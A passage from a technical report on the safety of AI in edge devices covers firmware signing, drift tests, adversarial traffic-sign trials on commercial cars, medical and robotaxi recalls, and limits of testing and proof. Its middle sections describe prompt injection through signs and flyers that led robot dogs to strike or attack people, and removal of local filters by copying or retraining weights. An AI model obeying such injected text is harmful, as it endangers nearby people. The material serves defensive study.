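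These dates show when a fix became available, not when owners installed it. If technicians visit each camera unit every six months, and the visits are spread evenly, a unit waits three months for a fix on average, and some wait up to six. A factory may wait longer for a planned shutdown, and a hospital cannot restart a ventilator while a patient depends on it. Uptane lists limited mobile data and insufficient power as further obstacles in vehicles. Manufacturers can instead send owners the update on a USB stick, but then they depend on the owners to use it.

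Isolated devices are also hard to count, because internet scans do not find them and they do not report their software version to the manufacturer. Statistics from connected products therefore probably understate update delays across a whole fleet. Connected devices can also run outdated software. Flock's online cameras, for example, reportedly use an old version of Android.

### Signature methods fixed in silicon

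An update cannot replace a chip's first start-up program, so anyone who could forge signatures that the program accepts could sign firmware for every product with that chip. Stronger checks later in the start-up sequence would not help, because the forged firmware could omit them. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a contribution to an online forum, Ounsworth (2025) proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for this problem.

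Updating the cryptography in embedded devices became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so a camera maker cannot tell from the statement whether the start-up check in its devices is affected. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

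A company can change the software on its servers within months, but a camera with the old method in its silicon needs a new chip. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that, three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of national security systems to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs said that patching cannot make such equipment post-quantum.

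*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and that the deadline for the federal government's full transition has moved from 2035 to 2030. Neither date binds an ordinary camera maker, but industrial equipment installed today may run until 2036 or later, so its maker also has to decide whether to use quantum-resistant methods.

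The NSA recommends signing firmware with a method called LMS, which relies only on a hash function *H*, the kind of one-way calculation that produces fingerprints. In a simplified version that signs a single digit *d* from 0 to 15, the manufacturer picks a secret number *x*, applies *H* to it 15 times and builds *H*¹⁵(*x*) into the chip. To sign *d*, the manufacturer publishes *H*ᵈ(*x*). The chip applies *H* another 15 − *d* times and checks that it gets the stored value.

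An attacker could apply *H* once more to turn a signature for 3 into one for 4. To prevent this, the manufacturer also signs the check digit 15 − *d* with a second secret. Raising *d* lowers the check digit, and the attacker would have to reverse *H* to sign the lower value.

Each pair of secrets is safe for only one signature. If the manufacturer signs both 3 and 9 with the same pair, an attacker can combine the two signatures and forge every digit between them. LMS therefore joins many one-time keys into a tree with a single public value. A tree with 20 levels allows about a million signatures, far more than a camera needs. Restoring the signing computer from a backup could lead to a key being reused. NIST requires signing in dedicated hardware that tracks used keys.

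ML-DSA, another NIST standard, has no such limit and is easier to manage. Its security relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems, unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will threaten real systems.

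Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises anyone already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now and to switch later if standards bodies recommend it. That is sensible for software, but a chip designer can't switch after the chip is made. The risk is greater with newer methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No product in use was affected, but a chip with HAWK in its start-up program would have kept the weakness permanently.

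CIRG encourages combining methods based on different mathematics. A chip could start firmware only if both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature are valid, so a forger would have to break both. This requires more storage and makes start-up slightly longer, which seems a minor drawback for a product that has to last 15 years.

### Detecting drift without correct answers

Secure updates keep the software genuine, but they do not show whether the model still suits the factory. To measure its accuracy, somebody would have to label new pictures by hand. An isolated unit can instead check whether its data has changed. One common test, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, compares recent values, such as the scores the model gives to detected people, with values from a period when the unit worked well:

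*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

*F*(*x*) is the share of values at or below *x*. Suppose 20% of the scores were below 0.7 when the unit was installed, and 35% are below 0.7 after the factory introduces new work clothes. *D* is then at least 0.15. For two sets of *n* independent values each, the test raises an alarm when

*D* > √[−ln(α/2) / *n*]

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 values in each set and α at 5%, the limit is about 0.06, and the test would detect the new clothes.

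However, a false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for a test that runs daily. One camera would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would raise 500 a day. Lowering α to one in 100,000 reduces this to about one every ten days across the fleet, but raises the limit to 0.11, so the test misses smaller changes. Real rates can be much higher, because neighbouring video frames are not independent. A manufacturer should sample frames over several days and measure the false-alarm rate on weeks in which nothing changed.

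Even a correct alarm shows only that the data has changed. Summer light, for example, may alter every picture without affecting accuracy. A missed alarm is more dangerous. If the model stops detecting people in the new clothes, those people produce no scores, and the remaining scores may look normal. The unit should therefore also monitor the pictures themselves, and record when a second sensor detects movement but the model finds nobody. This comparison needs no labels and is a more direct sign that the model is missing people.

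### Language models without a server

When people use a language model through a company's server, the company can filter requests and answers, keep records, suspend accounts and notice when many users try the same attack. It can also change the model for everyone at once. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they are increasing the safeguards around their models so that the models don't help attack widely used cryptography.

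A model that runs entirely on a customer's device has no outside supervision. The manufacturer can install a local filter and protect it with secure boot, but cannot update the filter during an outage and learns of misuse only if somebody reports it. A customer who can copy the weights to another computer can run the model without the filter. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still helps, although someone who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

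The manufacturer of a robot controlled by a language model can at least limit what the model does. Microsoft recommends a mediator, a separate program with fixed rules that allows only listed actions, restricts their settings and limits how often they occur. The mediator works without a connection, and its limits still apply if a misleading instruction, such as text on a sign in front of the robot's camera, changes the model's behaviour. But a mediator that checks movements doesn't stop the model from giving harmful advice in a conversation. It also cannot guarantee that every permitted action is safe, so Microsoft wants independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for actions with serious consequences.

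### What isolation gains

The lack of supervision also benefits users, because no company stores their conversations or video. The recordings can still leak if someone steals the device, as the Flock camera showed, but the thief gets only that device's data, not a server's store of everyone's data. A device that needs no server also keeps working if its manufacturer goes out of business.

The strongest security argument for keeping a device offline is that it reduces exposure to remote attacks. In the robot database, attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. These figures may understate the share of physical flaws, because researchers may look more often for remote ones, which are easier to study and more serious. The 897 also include flaws that attackers can exploit over Bluetooth or local Wi-Fi,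 even when a robot has no internet connection. The Vision 60's control page, for example, was open to anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network. To get the full benefit of keeping a robot offline, a manufacturer also has to switch off unused radios and require a login on the rest.

If Shark's vacuums had not shared a cloud service, nobody could have used a certificate from one vacuum to control others through it, but Shark could not have repaired them all from its servers either. A reasonable compromise for the camera unit is to keep it off the internet during production and connect it through a factory gateway during planned maintenance, when the robot is stopped. The unit can then fetch updates, new key lists and the correct time, and send its logs. A stolen key or known flaw can remain usable for as long as the interval between connections, so the manufacturer should set that interval according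 to the risk and state it in the instructions.

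## Trials on commercial products and records of failures in use

Even if the camera unit is kept off the internet, an attacker can hold a printed pattern up to its lens, and the factory floor will sometimes contain things that were not in the training pictures. In trials, researchers deliberately alter a product's surroundings and observe how it reacts. Recalls, official warnings and crash investigations record what went wrong in ordinary use.

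Trials test commercial products under known conditions, but only a few products for a few hours. Records of failures in use can cover whole fleets for years, but they include a failure only if somebody notices it, reports it and assigns it a cause.

### Altered traffic signs on commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera to read traffic signs and display them on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving conditions. Most other studies tested research models, so it was unclear how many cars on the road were vulnerable.

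*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, reports tests of three published attacks on four cars from leading US brands. All three are hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' own models, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on transfer, in which a pattern made for one model also misleads another.

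The researchers drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs in an empty rooftop car park. They made three runs for each combination of attack, detector, car and sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars recognised every sign.

| Attack | Published success when transferred to other models | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
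|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack that had transferred best between research models failed on every car. The only successes were two known sticker attacks on stop signs, which fooled the same car in all three runs. The other three cars resisted every attack tested, so the overall success rate of 6.67% describes none of the four well.

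Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail in all three runs about one time in 16. The low speed probably also helped the cars, because they had about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles an hour. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

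### Why a hidden sign is hard to keep hidden

Part of the explanation is that many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars reacted as though the sign were still there.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

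P(real sign stays hidden) = *p*ⁿ

P(fake sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, the car misses the real sign only 3% of the time but accepts the fake one 97% of the time. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the actual gap may be smaller. Both attacks would still score 50% on a test that reports the average success per frame.

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the memory. The estimated effectiveness of some hiding attacks fell from 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model. A stolen model might still help someone design an attack specifically to defeat the memory.

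But memory cannot fully explain the results, because the one car without memory resisted every attack, and two attacks succeeded against a car that had it. The commercial models probably also differ from the research models in ways that affect the outcome of an attack, such as their training data.

The camera unit in the robot cell could use a similar memory. Once it has detected a person, it could treat the cell as occupied until it sees that person leave or a worker resets the unit. An attacker would then have to hide the person from the first frame to the last. However, a single false detection would stop the robot for longer.

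### Signs that give instructions

Some newer robots and experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and can read words in a scene. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed misleading signs for four systems guided by such models: emergency drone landing, driving, aerial object tracking and control of a real robotic vehicle. The signs consistently worked better than earlier attacks. These were research systems, so the results do not give a failure rate for any product on sale.

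VicOne, which sells security products for robots, demonstrated an attack on a robot dog at a Taiwanese security conference in 2026. The dog made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then placed a flyer over the picture. The flyer had large, bold words about fighting, and the dog raised its fists instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne had trained the dog's model itself. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would work on a robot as its maker ships it.

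A closer test of a commercial product took place at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a Unitree Go2 robot dog that attacked a person after people had merely talked to it. This too was a demonstration for an audience, so it cannot replace repeated runs under recorded conditions.

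Written instructions may transfer between products better than stickers do, because they exploit the ability to read, which all these models share, rather than numerical quirks that can differ from one model to the next. Nobody has yet tested this on several commercial robots the way Wang and colleagues tested cars. A plain person detector, like the one in the camera unit, cannot read, so this attack does not work on it.

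### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has the most detailed records of AI products failing in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and researchers can match it with the agency's recall database. A recall can mean correcting a device, for example with a software update, rather than returning it to the factory.

| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Time to recall |
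|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43.4% of recalls within 12 months |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls of those 60 devices. It counted each device affected by a recall separately, so a fault shared by several related products appears several times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls and about 935,000 units. Another 44 recalls involved delays or loss of function. The share of recalls within the first year was about double that for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k) clearance. This route does not require a prospective trial on people.

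Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, separated software sold on its own from software sold as part of a physical device. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%) and 29 of 239 combined products (12.1%). The combined products more closely resemble edge devices, since standalone programs may run on an ordinary hospital computer. Their higher recall rate may reflect hardware faults rather than worse AI, because a product with a sensor, a power supply and a casing has more parts that can fail.

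The most useful source on the causes of recalls is *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025). It compares 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices that had 510(k) clearance.

| Recorded cause | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |
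| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% |
| Process control | 7% | 11% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 11% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% |

Software is the main recorded cause of recalls, but "software design" could mean a badly trained model, a mistake in preprocessing or a button that opens the wrong patient's file. The list of causes has no separate category for the AI model or for deliberate attacks, so a recall prompted by an attack would be recorded under another heading.

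Use error explains only 1% of the recalls that Chen and colleagues examined, whereas problems with use were the most common kind that Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices (12 of 43). The results differ because the studies counted different things. Chen's team used the cause that the manufacturer settled on for each recall. Ren's team used US problem reports about a device and notices from European regulators, whether or not those problems led to its recall. For example, a nurse may accurately report that staff misread a screen, and the manufacturer may later accurately give the screen's bad design as the cause of a recall.

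Weak testing before sale may also contribute. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for year of clearance, medical specialty and type of company. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Devices whose records did not state whether there had been a study had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

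None of these percentages is a failure rate per patient, because the recall database does not record how often each device is used. A fault is far more likely to be found in a scanner that examines 100 people a day than in one that is rarely used.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. Their self-driving software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had entered closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, in some cases after driving past ramp closure signs. This was Waymo's fourth safety recall in 28 months.

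Five months later, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final fix and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes a second recall filed the same day for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. It also cites a report that puts the number of vehicles at 3,871, which is closer to the June figure.

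California's motor vehicle department barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways a few days before the two recalls. It cited three entries into restricted construction zones and an attempt to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. Both statements can be true, because a car can enter a work zone several times without encountering a worker.

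The fault in these cases lay in the self-driving software, and none of the accounts mentions an attacker or a hardware failure. They do not establish which part of the software failed. The perception model may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them but the planning software failed to treat the lane as closed. The repair depends on which part failed, because retraining the perception model would not fix a planning error.

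The number of miles driven on freeways is also missing, so nobody can tell whether eleven entries is many or few for a fleet of that size, or compare them with the mistakes of human drivers at the same roadworks.

### What a crashed car's computer revealed

A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows how investigators can separate these parts and how much their work depends on who controls the data. Thadani and Siddiqui reported the story for the Washington Post in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

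On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a couple standing beside their parked truck, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up a dropped phone. Shortly after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras and software had detected. After the server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

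About two months later, a police investigator, who could not read the data himself, took the car's Autopilot computer and its media computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on risked starting automatic updates and overwriting the deleted snapshot.

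For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The hacker objected and worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the storage that can be searched without switching on the computer. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

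A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on Tesla's servers deliberately, but Tesla later told the court that it had held the data all along. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered it to pay what the victims' side had spent on recovering it.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres away and a pedestrian about 35 metres away, but had planned a path through the truck. The camera and the detection model had therefore worked, at least in those frames, and the failure came later, in the software that decides how to respond to a detection. Tesla argued that the data proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. The jury found Tesla 33% liable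 and awarded $243 million against it, and Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Asking manufacturers to hand over signed, read-only recordings would not have helped in this case, because Tesla maintained that it had nothing to hand over. It might be safer for the car to send the record to the manufacturer and an independent body at the same time, and to keep its own copy until an investigator releases it.

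Breaking into a car's systems to extract crash data is becoming less realistic as a fallback. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Flaws and accidents in working robots

Industry has good records of security flaws in robots but much weaker ones of injuries caused by their AI. The security firm IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots in 2017, including models from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics, and found nearly 50 flaws, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). Modern Robotics reports that attackers could exploit 167 (65.5%) of the 255 robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database over a network, without a login or any action by the user. The group judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

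That last figure is the group's own assessment of what might happen, not a count of attacks or injuries. VicOne helped build the database, and according to a notice on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, researchers from VicOne's robot laboratory organise the group's events. VicOne sells robot security and gains if the threat looks serious. But the database contains only publicly disclosed flaws, so others can check the ratings.

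INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cyber security agency, describes one of the flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog. The dog and its control app exchange messages without cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. The fault is in the communication software, so improving the robot's AI model would not fix it.

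Flaws in AI models rarely appear in such records. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that attacks on sensors and AI models have almost no entries in the CVE system, the public numbering scheme for security flaws. The system is less suited to a detector that overlooks people in certain jackets than to a coding error in a particular software version, which the manufacturer can patch. Nobody can list every jacket that causes the detector to fail or promise that the next version will recognise the people wearing them.

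Figures for use are just as scarce. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* repeats BMW's statement that a humanoid robot helped to produce more than 30,000 cars, but estimating the risk of injury requires the number of hours the robot spent within reach of people. Bypassed safeguards, which respondents to the German survey considered common, can also hide the cause of an accident. If someone gets hurt after a colleague has bypassed the camera unit, whoever writes the report may simply blame the robot, although the AI was not controlling it.

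### Do ordinary faults outnumber attacks?

Engineers often assume that ordinary faults cause far more failures than attackers do. The medical and transport records seem to support them, since neither the studies of recalls nor the accounts of Waymo's robotaxis and the Key Largo crash attribute a failure to an attack. But a record contains only the failures that somebody recognised. If *F* failures come from faults and *A* from attacks, and investigators correctly identify shares *d*_F and *d*_A of them, then

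recorded faults / recorded attacks = (*F* × *d*_F) / (*A* × *d*_A)

The formula omits the amount of use because both kinds of failure come from the same fleet over the same period. Missing mileage therefore prevents a comparison between Waymo and human drivers, but not between faults and attacks within Waymo's fleet. The recognition rates matter much more, since if a record contains 100 faults and one attack, the two could be equally common only if investigators were 100 times as likely to recognise a fault as an attack.

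Failure records probably miss some attacks. A city notices when a thief takes a roadside camera, as happened to Flock, and a hospital notices when criminals lock its computers. But if someone puts a sticker on a traffic sign to fool a car and removes it before investigators arrive, the car's log contains only a missed sign, and the manufacturer would probably record a software fault. Medical recall records can't be used to check for attacks, because their list of causes has no category for them.

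Ordinary faults are under-reported too. A doctor who disagrees with an AI's reading may ignore it, and a worker who restarts a frozen camera may not tell anyone. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons not to disclose both kinds of failure.

The engineers are probably right about physical injuries so far. Closed lanes, faulty measurements and inattentive drivers occur every day without anyone planning them, whereas an attacker needs a motive, access and a method that works on the actual product. The trials on commercial cars suggest that such a method is harder to find than laboratory results imply. The engineers' claim is much weaker for stolen data and hijacked cameras, because the best-documented cases, such as the Verkada break-in, were attacks.

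Past counts of incidents also predict attacks less well than faults. The number of cars that misread roadworks changes gradually, along with the number of cars and roadworks, but attacks on a robot can go from none to thousands within days of someone publishing an easy method. An attack using the flaw in Unitree's humanoid robot could reportedly spread between robots over Bluetooth, although Modern Robotics notes that the researcher tested this on only two robots in one room.

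Manufacturers could make the records more informative at little cost. If the camera unit stored the pictures from the seconds before each stop, near miss or accident, an investigator could check whether a printed pattern was in view. The list of causes could also show the AI model separately from other software, and include deliberate interference and "unknown".

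## Safety arguments: what testing, proof and independent monitors can support

A product builds up a failure record only once people are already working beside it. Before selling the first camera unit, the maker has to argue from tests, proofs and the design that dangerous failures will be rare enough. The required rate depends on the product and the applicable standard. This section uses one dangerous failure per million hours as an example.

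### How long a test has to last

The 3/*n* rule for missed deadlines also applies to dangerous failures, with *n* counted in hours. If they occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is exp(−λ*n*). A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which such a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance:

exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

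Supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one device. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the test must last 4.7 million hours.

Testing becomes impractically slow when the allowed failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units.

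Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test should lead an observer to expect. For someone with no earlier opinion about the product, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for three million hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another three million without failure is only 50%. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs strong reasons beyond that record, such as a very simple design.

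Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours of testing from before the repair do not automatically count for the repaired version.

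An hour in which nobody enters the cell does not test whether the camera unit detects people. For missed detections, *n* should therefore be the number of entries, so 3,000 entries without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The millions of frames of empty floor between entries are useful only for measuring false alarms.

### Why a large fleet is weaker evidence than it looks

A manufacturer with 10,000 units in continuous use collects three million hours in twelve and a half days. Those hours are sound evidence of safety only if they are representative, the software stays the same and the manufacturer counts every failure.

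Twelve days of operation in March don't test the units in summer light or around people wearing winter coats. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to the next. If most of the 10,000 units are in car factories, their record is weak evidence of how a unit will perform in a bakery, where there is steam and flour in the air.

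Some faults also appear only after a device has run for a long time. A counter that records milliseconds in 32 bits returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the software mishandles the reset, no unit fails in the first twelve days, but every unit that restarted after the same update later fails on the same day. Units with identical weights can also fail together. If one fails to detect a new style of work jacket, the others probably will too. The fleet's average failure rate might look acceptable even though many units fail at once.

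Faults that rarely cause errors individually can also cause them more often together. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A twelve-day trial of 10,000 units has about a 7% chance of revealing any given one of these faults. If the unit fails to detect a worker who then leaves the cell unharmed, probably nobody will report the error.

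Computers have become much faster since 1993, so a manufacturer can now simulate millions of entries. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that this eases the shortage of testing time. The doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including whatever decides if an answer was right. For the camera unit, someone would have to show that simulated glare affects the model as real glare does.

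The pair also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a failure probability below some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can do, so it differs between a few lines of code with no operating system and an air traffic control network.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined set, instead of testing samples. For a network that classifies images, the property proved is usually robustness, which means that a correctly classified picture keeps its classification when each brightness value changes by at most ε.

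A toy detector with one input *x* shows the method. It reports a person when its score *z* is above 0.15:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x* − 0.5), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.1), *z* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The verifier must prove that the network reports a person for every *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. It calculates the range of each hidden value, then combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ to get a lower bound on *z*.

| Range of *x* | Range of *h*₁ | Range of *h*₂ | Lower bound on *z* |
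|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The bound for the whole range, 0.1, is too low to complete the proof. The true minimum is 0.3, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ rise together, so *h*₁ cannot be at its lowest while *h*₂ is at its highest. Splitting the range in two gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.5, which are high enough. But halving the ranges of only ten inputs produces 1,024 cases, and a picture has thousands of inputs. Practical tools therefore use tighter bounds and split on whether individual neurons are on or off.

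An annual competition shows which problems these tools attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe tasks such as these:

| Task | Weights | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Ranges of five inputs that describe the aircraft |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 in every brightness value |
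| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 brightness values |

The competition covered these sizes, and the tools did not solve every case. In the main track, the winning tool settled 2,575 cases, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Three of the seven tools each gave between 2 and 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, so a manufacturer should check a proof with more than one tool.

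The third row is the closest to a robot cell, and it shows how narrow the properties are. A camera on a bracket beside a running motor moves by more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The larger gap is that engineers can write a formula for "every picture close to this one", but not for "every picture that contains a person", so the proofs do not cover a worker in an unfamiliar jacket. Collision warnings are better suited to proof because five numbers describe the situation, and a rule can cover whole ranges of them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes a related competition on small networks that act as controllers, in which the proof covers the controlled machine's behaviour as well as the network.

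### What the proof leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of the product, not to the product. A proof about a neural network does not cover a dirty lens, a preprocessing mistake, a flipped bit or a late output.

A proof about a neural network may not account for how the device does arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the ideal network, which computes with exact numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds after each step. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In a common 64-bit format with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and some vary the order from run to run.

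The researchers built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on a chosen type of system. Every verifier they tested approved networks that were unsafe once deployed. The attack requires a malicious designer, so it matters most to manufacturers who buy models from others. But Kaulen and colleagues found that harmless networks are affected too, because rounding made some counterexamples break a property on one machine but not on another.

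Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a solution, because its rounding error has a known limit. Many edge devices already compute in whole numbers, so a verifier could in principle reproduce their arithmetic exactly if the chip maker documents how the chip rounds.

### Why the shipped model needs its own tests

A converter turns a trained model into a file for a particular chip and usually reduces its precision to 8 bits. Developers often accept the result if its overall accuracy matches the original's. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) instead compared individual decisions, using five public models and four converters.

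None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed a single decision. The 8-bit versions did:

| Model and converter | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| MobileNetV3, LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 |
| MobileNetV3, TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 |

An accuracy check would detect the changes in the last row but not those in the first, where the conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. The converter uses a sample of 256 calibration pictures to choose its scales, and converting ResNet-50 again with a different sample changed 3.44% of decisions. These models choose among 1,000 categories, so a person detector's decisions might change less often. Rane also ran the phone software on an ordinary computer processor.

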